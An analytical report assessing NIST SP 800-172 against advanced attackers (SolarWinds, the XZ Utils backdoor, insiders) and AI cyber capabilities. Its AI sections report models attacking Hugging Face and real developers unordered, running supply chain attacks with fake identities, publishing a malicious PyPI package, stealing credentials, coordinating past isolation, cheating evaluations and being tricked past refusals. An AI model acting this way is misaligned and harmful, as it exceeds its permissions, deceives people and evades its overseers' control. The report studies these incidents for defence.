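CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the malicious code. It had seen the hackers get no further with victims whose networks were set up this way. CISA added that some agencies might not be able to operate under such a restriction.

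SP 800-172 requires companies to isolate systems and control the information that flows between them. A company could have met both requirements by cutting its Orion server off from the internet, which would have prevented the theft even with the malicious code on the server. But the agency decides how strong the isolation must be, so another company could have complied with weaker isolation and received a late warning at best. Against an update altered before signing, the grade is "detects and contains it" if the product can't reach the internet, and "only raises its cost" if it can.

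### A subverted open-source project

Anyone can read open-source software and propose changes to it, and many commercial products contain it. An attacker can get into an open-source project without breaking in if its volunteers let him join.

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a joint maintainer who could publish new versions.

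The versions Jia Tan published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it affected the program administrators use to log in remotely and would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands there. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, so programmers who read the public source code wouldn't have seen them.

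Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a computer's performance when he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test and early-release editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most companies use.

A compliant company would probably have been spared, but only because Freund noticed the delay. Otherwise, the backdoor might have entered the stable editions a few months later. The company's supply chain assessment might not have mentioned XZ Utils, since the software would have arrived inside another product. Even a careful assessor who looked at the project might have been reassured to see that an overworked volunteer had found a capable helper. That helper, Jia Tan, planted the backdoor and signed the releases, so a signature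 check would have passed.

The backdoor would have been harder to spot than the one in Orion because it didn't contact its owner, so there would have been no strange traffic until he connected to it. Isolation would have helped if the company allowed remote logins only from inside its network, since he would first have needed another way in. Once somebody published a warning, the company's automated inventory, which can track each program's version, could also have helped staff find affected computers within hours. These measures reduce the damage but don't reliably stop a theft before the warning, so the grade is "only raises its cost".

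Nobody has publicly established who controlled the Jia Tan account. The patience suggests a state, and inserting a flaw is a Tier V method. But the work may have needed only a few programmers for a little over two years, which would cost far less than the billions of dollars that the Defense Science Board associated with created vulnerabilities. A well-funded Tier IV gang could probably have afforded it.

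### Altered hardware

The 2021 edition offers little protection against a chip modified before delivery. A root of trust can confirm that a computer is loading the approved software, but it can't show that the chips are sound, and it is itself hardware from a supplier. Ross and colleagues mention switching suppliers as one way to make a company's operations less predictable, which could leave an attacker unsure which delivery to alter. If the chip has to send the drawings out over the company's network, isolation and monitoring may still catch it, so the grade is "only raises its cost". If it transmits to a receiver in the building next door, as the typewriters in Project GUNMAN did, the 2021 edition offers no defense.

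### A recruited or coerced employee

The 2021 edition has two requirements about staff. The company must carry out enhanced screening, such as additional background checks, and regularly reassess who needs access to the sensitive information. It must also protect its systems if damaging information about an employee comes to light, for example by restricting or auditing what that person does.

Screening is best at finding problems that already exist, such as an applicant's gambling debts or false employment history. But suppose a foreign service threatens the brother, living abroad, of an engineer who has worked for the company for nine years and has a spotless record. She has good reason to keep the threat secret, so the company may never receive the information that would trigger the second requirement. Neither requirement covers the supplier's staff, and the company would not have screened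 Jia Tan.

Dual authorization is more useful here. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make it harder for two dishonest employees to collude. If 40 people can approve the export of a drawing library and the company picks the second approver at random, a spy with one accomplice in the group has a 1 in 39 chance of being paired with him. With four accomplices, or five recruits in all, the chance is about 10 per cent.

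However, the engineer may not need to export the library. She can open the drawings she works on and photograph the screen with her phone, and no program on the network will record the photograph. SP 800-172's grade against a recruited employee is "only raises its cost".

### Physical access

Physical protection is one of four families, or groups of requirements, that have no enhanced requirements in the 2021 edition. The company has to rely on the SP 800-171 baseline, which includes limiting who can enter and escorting visitors. The gap is odd because NIST's own definition of an APT includes physical attack.

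Some of the other requirements help indirectly. If a cleaner plugs a small computer into a network socket behind a printer, the network should refuse it because it isn't a recognised device. A penetration test can also include attempts to get into the building. But a device that sits between a keyboard and a computer and records what people type doesn't have to join the network, and the cleaner could collect it a week later. The grade is "only raises its cost", and most of that increase comes from the baseline.

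### What Revision 3 adds

The details of Revision 3 given here come from the September 2025 draft, so the final edition may differ.

The draft adds a family for system and services acquisition, with one requirement, and another for supply chain risk management, with five. It matches each requirement to a control in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures, and revises the wording to agree with that catalogue. The descriptions in the table are based on those controls, and the last column is an inference.

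| Requirement in the draft | What it involves | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization | Designing or modifying critical components for the organisation's own use | Little, since ordinary companies bought Orion ready-made |
| Notification agreements | Having suppliers agree to report compromises | Not in time, because SolarWinds didn't know about its own |
| Inspection of systems or components | Checking equipment for signs of tampering | Mainly against altered hardware |
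| Component authenticity | Detecting counterfeits and keeping them out | No, because Orion and XZ Utils were both genuine |
| Provenance | Recording where components come from and who has changed them | Slightly: the record would have named Jia Tan, correctly, as a maintainer |
| Pedigree | Checking what a product contains and where its parts came from | Possibly, by showing that the packaged XZ release differed from the public code |

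Pedigree looks the most useful of the six against a planted flaw, but it takes a lot of work. Release packages often differ from the public code for innocent reasons, so someone has to understand each difference. A large product may contain hundreds of open-source parts. The draft's separate requirement to identify the most critical components would help the company decide where to look first.

Notification agreements, inspection and component authenticity aren't especially advanced measures. According to the draft, all three already belong to NIST's standard set for federal systems of moderate importance, but SP 800-171 left them out. A contractor that adopts them is therefore catching up with ordinary federal practice.

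According to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, much of the new material is about acquisition and the supply chain, but the draft's numbers offer little support for this. Only six of its 79 new entries are in those two families. Including four closely related entries, on supplier diversity, training in spotting counterfeits, the search for critical components and control of deliveries, brings the total to ten, or about one in eight.

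The draft also withdraws several of the 2021 requirements discussed above, including both on the supply chain, both on screening, and those on verifying critical software, keeping a trusted store of approved software, controlling information flows and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. Ross and colleagues explain that withdrawn requirements are either no longer relevant or covered elsewhere, including in Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which has its own supply chain family. The Pentagon still uses the older baseline of 110 requirements, which has no such family. If an agency combined that baseline with Revision 3 of SP 800-172, the contractor might no longer have to keep a supply chain plan.

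The draft adds signed access agreements and citizenship requirements for staff. A citizenship rule would keep out some foreign agents, but an intelligence service can also bribe or blackmail citizens.

The draft of Revision 3 does add physical requirements. One is for intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment, and the other is for control over system components entering and leaving the building. Another requirement restricts the use of ports, such as those for flash drives. A camera might record the cleaner behind the printer, and a log of deliveries would make it harder to swap one computer for another. Wiley advises contractors to involve their physical security staff in planning, because the new requirements assume an adversary who can attack both buildings and networks.

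The next table puts these judgements together.

| Method | Grade under the 2021 edition | Grade under the Revision 3 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Update altered after the maker signs it | Blocks it, if the software is on the list | Same |
| Update altered before the maker signs it | Detects and contains it, if the product can't reach the internet; otherwise only raises its cost | Same |
| Subverted open-source project | Only raises its cost | Only raises its cost, by more |
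| Altered hardware that uses the company's network | Only raises its cost | Only raises its cost, by more |
| Altered hardware with a receiver nearby | Has no answer | Only raises its cost |
| Recruited or coerced employee | Only raises its cost | About the same |
| Physical access | Only raises its cost, mostly through the baseline | Only raises its cost, by more |

### Does containment work if the way in was planted?

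A supporter of SP 800-172 could argue that it doesn't matter much how the attacker got in. Ross and colleagues designed the 2021 edition assuming that some intruders would get past the outer defences, and a planted flaw is one more way to do that. The intruder still has to move around, find the drawings and send them out.

The five-step intrusion in the previous section supports this argument up to a point. With a 30 per cent chance of detection at each step, the intruder had about a 17 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If a planted flaw in the remote access device makes his entry undetectable, the company can still detect him at the other four steps, and his chance of going unnoticed rises only to about 24 per cent.

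The result is worse if the planted flaw is in a product like Orion. A program that monitors a whole network may already have passwords for much of the equipment on it, so the intruder could also skip moving around and gaining privileges. He would only have to search for files and remove them, with a 49 per cent chance of doing both unseen. A flaw in the security tools could be worse still, because the analysts would be relying on reports that the intruder controlled. The Revision 3 draft requires isolating security tools from the rest of the system, which should make that harder.

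A company should therefore be most suspicious of its most powerful products. An administrator's monitoring program needs to reach every router in the building, but it rarely needs to contact an unfamiliar server abroad.

The SolarWinds victims that blocked outgoing connections are the best evidence for containment, but the hackers had up to 18,000 organisations to choose from and could ignore any that didn't respond. If the drone engine company had been their only target, they could have looked for another way to reach the server. The roughly 99 per cent of customers that the hackers left alone don't show that containment works either, since most were probably of no interest to the SVR.

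A stronger objection is that a Tier VI attacker can put people and hardware inside the contained area. Suppose the company moves its drawings to a locked room whose computers have no outside connection. The SolarWinds method would fail because the malicious code couldn't connect to the attacker's servers. But an intelligence service could recruit one of the engineers who work there. She knows which drawings are real, so decoys won't fool her, and she doesn't need to steal a password. If she photographs the drawings and carries the photos out, she avoids all five steps at which the company hoped to catch an intruder. The service could also get a computer with a hidden transmitter delivered to the room.

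Containment still has some value against such a service. If 500 employees could once open the drawings and only 12 can now enter the room, the service has far fewer people to recruit from, and the company can get to know those 12 well. The company can also divide the drawings so that no engineer sees the whole engine. The service would then have to recruit several people, any of whom might report the attempt. NIST similarly suggests splitting information across several systems so that a thief who reaches one doesn't get everything.

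The argument for containment is therefore fairly strong at Tier V, where a planted product usually gives attackers only part of what they need and they have to get the rest through a network the company can watch. It is weak at Tier VI, where an employee in the right job may give them everything they need.

### Grades for Tiers V and VI

| Tier of the method | All 35 requirements of the 2021 edition | Revision 3, judged from the draft |
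|---|---|---|
| V | Only raises its cost | Only raises its cost, by more |
| VI | Has no answer | Only raises its cost |

CMMC Level 3 would do no better than the first column, because its requirements are a selection from the 2021 edition.

Tier V gets the same grade as Tier IV. The attacker is harder to keep out, but once inside he faces many of the same obstacles. Complete physical isolation would raise the grade to "detects and contains it" for planted software that has to communicate over the internet, although the company might contain the software without detecting it.

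The 2021 edition gets a lower grade against Tier VI than against most of the individual methods because the attacker can combine methods and choose the combination the company is least prepared for. An intelligence service that can alter a computer before delivery and rent the flat next door can avoid the company's firewalls, decoys and analysts, and nothing in the 2021 edition would clearly stop it.

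Revision 3's better grade at Tier VI is the least certain of the four. It depends on alarms, control of deliveries and inspection of equipment, which force an intelligence service to take more risks. But inspection only works if the inspector can recognise tampering. The NSA needed months to find the typewriter bug even with a warning from an ally, which a contractor checking a delivery of laptops would not have.

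## Do AI systems find and exploit new vulnerabilities?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

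In this case an attacker handed most of the work to a model. A model can also help a person who does most of the work, for instance by writing an exploit that the person couldn't. And it can attack something that nobody told it to attack. The Defense Science Board's tiers rank people and organisations, so a model has no tier of its own. But we can still ask whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws, as Tiers III and IV require.

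### What the model did in the Chinese campaign

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping a victim's network, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People picked the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example the model worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

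The estimate measures effort, not importance. Choosing whom to attack may take a minute but matters more than an hour of scanning. People had also built the software that divided each attack into small tasks for Claude.

Anthropic doesn't mention a zero-day in its account. Claude found vulnerabilities in the targets and wrote code to exploit them, but a vulnerability can be a common mistake in a company's own website that any free scanner could detect. Such a mistake is much easier to find than an unknown flaw in a product that thousands of companies use. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools and did little advanced exploit development. On this evidence, its methods were mostly Tier II, like Salt Typhoon's.

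Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords it reported stealing didn't work, and some of its important discoveries turned out to be public information. The group had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is better evidence about scale, which the Board considered a major difference between Tiers III and IV. Claude worked on several targets at once, and Anthropic wrote that such systems can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. The campaign therefore combined Tier II methods with something close to a Tier IV workforce. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude, so the group may have used zero-days elsewhere.

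### Zero-days found by Claude Mythos Preview

Much stronger evidence about new flaws came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers had the model search real open-source programs for flaws. They put each program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then filtered out flaws too obscure to matter. The researchers wanted unknown flaws because the model couldn't have memorised them during training.

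The model can reportedly find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. That is only five times the price of the most expensive attack toolkit the Board described, and those toolkits exploited flaws that were already public.

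A count of the flaws a model finds can make it look more useful to a spy than it is. The OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a computer, so a spy would have had little use for it. Carlini and colleagues thought that another flaw the model found, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The researchers also tested how well Mythos Preview writes exploits, using flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed these flaws in the browser's next version, so the test measured exploit writing and not discovery.

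In another test, the model had to both find and exploit flaws. The researchers ran it once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and it took full control of ten fully updated targets. That is about one success in 700 runs, but an attacker may need only one flaw if it's in the right product. In a separate case, the model combined four flaws to break out of a web browser's protective barriers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that this ability to build complete attacks had worried them most.

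In the same work, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on another computer, and they had a complete, working exploit the next morning. As engineers at an AI company, they probably knew far more about software than the Board's Tier I attacker. The work also doesn't report how often such requests failed. Still, the engineers used a Tier III method without Tier III skill, much as a spyware customer does.

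### How many flaws the maintainers confirmed

An open-source program usually has maintainers, who decide what goes into it and are in the best position to say whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
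| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The count doesn't include how many flaws the maintainers confirmed, and they can answer a report without confirming the flaw. A fix is better evidence, because maintainers rarely change a program to correct a flaw they don't believe is real. They had fixed at least 629 flaws, or about 12 per cent of those reported. The number they confirmed is probably higher, since fixes take time and Anthropic may not hear about all of them.

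The outside firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the rate may be different for the 31,590 that the firms haven't reviewed. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

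The model's severity ratings have looked less reliable as reviewers have checked more of them. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with its rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. By May, they had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed only 62 per cent as high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Through this programme, the company gives selected organisations early access to the model so that they can repair their software.

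*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, is one of the harshest criticisms. It denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and it objects that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Many more flaws have fixes now than when the post appeared in June. Anthropic also publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so others can later check that it hasn't changed the details, but most of those details are still secret. If Schneier is right that other models are just as good, that shouldn't reassure defenders, because more systems can then do Tier III work.

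The Firefox results are harder to dismiss because Mozilla, the browser's maker, acted on them. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That is about three times the 90 zero-days that Google counted as used by attackers across all products in 2025. Many of the 271 may have been useless to an attacker, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

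### The simulated company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models made by other organisations, so it isn't evaluating its own products. In one test, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over an entire simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed 3 of 10.

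Ten runs are too few to prove that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes in their 20 runs about 18 per cent of the time by luck. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 runs on AISI's simulated industrial control system, which no model had finished before. Later models have probably gone further on the company network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the full simulation.

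AISI's test left out several obstacles a real intruder would face. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and wasn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

These gaps matter for judging SP 800-172 because a company that meets the 2021 edition relies mainly on its staff to notice a Tier III intruder, and AISI's network had no staff to do so. A model that works very fast may also be easier to spot. During the Chinese campaign, Claude at times made several requests per second, and Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of the sustained activity.

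The test also provides little evidence about zero-days, because AISI's experts built the vulnerabilities into the network. It mainly measures whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack, which is closer to the work of a Tier IV team than to the discovery of new vulnerabilities that defines Tier III. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so an attacker could afford many attempts, and the earlier detection calculation shows how much repeated attempts can help.

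### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require their strongest protections for models that reach the Critical level of cyber capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that level for a model called Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach it.

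A model can qualify by meeting either of two conditions, which appear in the last two columns below.

| | The Board's Tier IV | First condition for Critical | Second condition for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Discovers new flaws and exploits them | To "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | To "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" |
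| Target | Not specified | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "hardened targets" |
| People | Organised teams of criminal or state professionals | "without human intervention" | They supply "only a high level desired goal" |
| Money | Well funded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A hardened system is one that its owner or maker has taken extra care to protect. Critical is therefore stricter than Tier IV in some ways. A Tier IV team could spend a year breaking into one poorly protected company, but a model that could do only that wouldn't qualify as Critical. Critical is less strict in other ways, because it doesn't require the model to stay hidden for months, replace tools that the victim has discovered or pay for anything.

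The published evidence indicates that Astra can find and exploit new flaws. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, Astra found two zero-days that weren't part of the test and used them in an exploit. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that benchmark used known vulnerabilities, so the result is more relevant to Tier II.

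It is harder to tell from outside whether Astra meets the exact wording. A browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems, although OpenAI may have unpublished results for others. OpenAI also summarises the level as working "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than the formal condition, "without human intervention". If an expert chose the target and restarted the model when it got stuck, the model would meet the summary but perhaps not the formal condition.

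OpenAI rated its own model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company may exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers, or understate them so that it can release the model sooner. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted its most advanced cyber abilities. That makes it less likely that OpenAI exaggerated only to impress customers, but it doesn't replace an independent test.

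### Attacks nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that can use software tools as well as write text. AISI has also disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during one of its routine tests.

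After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the released model, now warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

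These cases show that a model can use its abilities without an attacker directing it. Defenders therefore have to consider models acting on their own as well as human attackers, although the methods a model can use are the same in either case. A company can't assume it's safe because no criminal or state wants its files.

### Safeguards and defenders

Ordinary criminals can't use all the capabilities measured in these tests. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and open-source developers. OpenAI measured Astra's exploit writing with a level of access called Daybreak Blue, which ordinary customers don't have. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

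If somebody made ten such requests and each had an independent 91.5 per cent chance of refusal, he would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. He would then face other filters, and OpenAI could close his account. One answer is also far less than a complete attack requires. In the Chinese campaign, the group deceived a model that Anthropic had trained to refuse such work, but the company caught it and banned the accounts.

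Some test results may also overstate the models' abilities. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way the testers didn't intend, so its score may not reflect the skill they wanted to measure.

Defenders can use the same tools, and they have some advantages, since they can fix a flaw everywhere at once and don't have to hide. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious. AISI had several models search its own research platform for weaknesses, and every model found something worth fixing. One weakness took five steps to exploit, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

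Repairs are slower. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that five months into Project Glasswing only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer. Companies repairing their own code have done better, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. They fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with help from another Claude model.

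A published fix can also help an attacker by revealing where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that public flaws still unfixed on some devices cause a large share of the real harm. This affects the grade for Tiers I and II, because SP 800-172 blocks those tiers' methods only if a company installs fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Faster exploit writing leaves less time to do that. A company that updates its routers monthly might have been safe when an exploit took six weeks to write, but not if one took a day.

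### How long the skill stays restricted

Safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The developer can't ban a user or take the model back.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading closed models. On cyber tasks, the open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated company network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

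Other testers reached somewhat different conclusions. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, considered much more than hacking and judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

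A lag of four to seven months matters because models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader could complete tasks about 55 per cent as long, and one seven months behind could complete tasks about 36 per cent as long.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. For Astra, released in September, the window would be January to April 2027. But AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. By late October, AISI had not reported on its blog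 that any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview.

The lag is also an average from past models, and it could end with little warning to defenders if a developer published a much stronger model. A contractor that needs a year or more to meet the enhanced requirements can't count on this skill staying restricted that long.

### Which elements of Tiers III and IV AI systems meet

The verdicts below are inferences from the public evidence.

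| Element | Tier | Do AI systems supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | III and IV | Yes: software makers have fixed hundreds of them |
| Writing working exploits for them | III and IV | Yes, mainly in tests by the models' own developers |
| Staying hidden in a network | III | Not shown: AISI's network had no defenders |
| Doing the work of a team | IV | Largely, in the Chinese campaign, but people had to check the results |
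| Organisation and money | IV | No: people supplied both |

AI systems therefore meet the main test for Tier III. A Tier II attacker with unrestricted access to a model like Mythos Preview could probably use Tier III methods against some targets. None of the results above shows a criminal or spy doing this to a real victim. The Chinese group attacked real organisations but isn't known to have used a zero-day, and the zero-days were found during developers' tests and defenders' searches.

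AI systems only partly meet the description of Tier IV. A model can replace much of a team's labour, so a gang of three might do what once took 20 people. The gang would still have to pay for computing, choose its victims and decide what to do when a defender removed it from a network.

The speed of AI systems may be a problem for defenders even when the methods are old. In one example from the Chinese campaign, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a victim's database with stolen passwords, copy the contents and sort them. CMMC Level 3 requires a company to be able to deploy its incident response team within 24 hours.

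## Can AI lift an attacker into Tiers V and VI?

A model that finds zero-days supplies the skill that defines Tier III, but the top two tiers require more than skill. The Defense Science Board described attackers in those tiers as able to spend billions of dollars and years of work, influence products before customers receive them, use spies and physical access, and run many operations at once. AI makes some of these capabilities much cheaper and barely affects others.

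### Money

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, with strong defences and, unlike in its earlier tests, no planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

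Comparing the $168 price of a break-in with the Board's billions is misleading, though a billion dollars would pay for about six million break-ins at that price. The Board's billions paid for creating vulnerabilities, while these models looked for existing ones. The price also excludes what OpenAI spent building the model, which a customer or a thief doesn't have to pay.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

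AI therefore reduces the cost of programming in a top-tier operation, but not the cost of bribes or of infiltrating a chip factory.

### Influence over products

Tampering with a product in the supply chain is the Board's main example of what Tier V attackers can do. In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had carried out complete supply chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked to. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). All the attacks took place in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the model's classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

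GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Much of this resembles the XZ Utils operation, but a model carried out every role. In many runs the model first requested permission. An automated reply left the decision to the model, which sometimes treated the reply as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state which systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked others.

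The 29.2 per cent combines how often the model chose to attack with how often the attack worked, so it isn't the success rate a criminal could expect. A criminal would order the attack, so the model would probably try more often, but real developers may be harder to deceive than simulated ones. AISI said the main limitation was that the model might have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

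AISI also has some evidence from real developers, which it didn't set out to collect. During a routine cyber test in July, agents exceeded their instructions in 10 of 122 runs (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In one case, an agent pressed a real open-source maintainer to accept malicious code and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it, but the maintainer refused. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

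AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off their classifiers. The software developer Simon Willison called their attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. One agent had reasoned that GitHub, where the developers shared their code, was probably real, but treated the developers as part of the test anyway, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

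Mythos 5 did get malicious code onto real computers in another company's test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the model had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers download software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get into a database.

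A configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet, and Anthropic later concluded that the model had also been reckless and had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. During the test, the model tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, and all of them failed. It managed without the number, but an attacker who needs money for bribes would still have to find that money himself.

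### Many operations at once

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' records.

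The agents also divided up the work. More than 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents then passed on parts of their assignments. To help the group, some ran experiments that could have ruined their own tasks, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

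OpenAI's statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that only OpenAI staff used. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the cause was a failure of security and of alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what its developers want).

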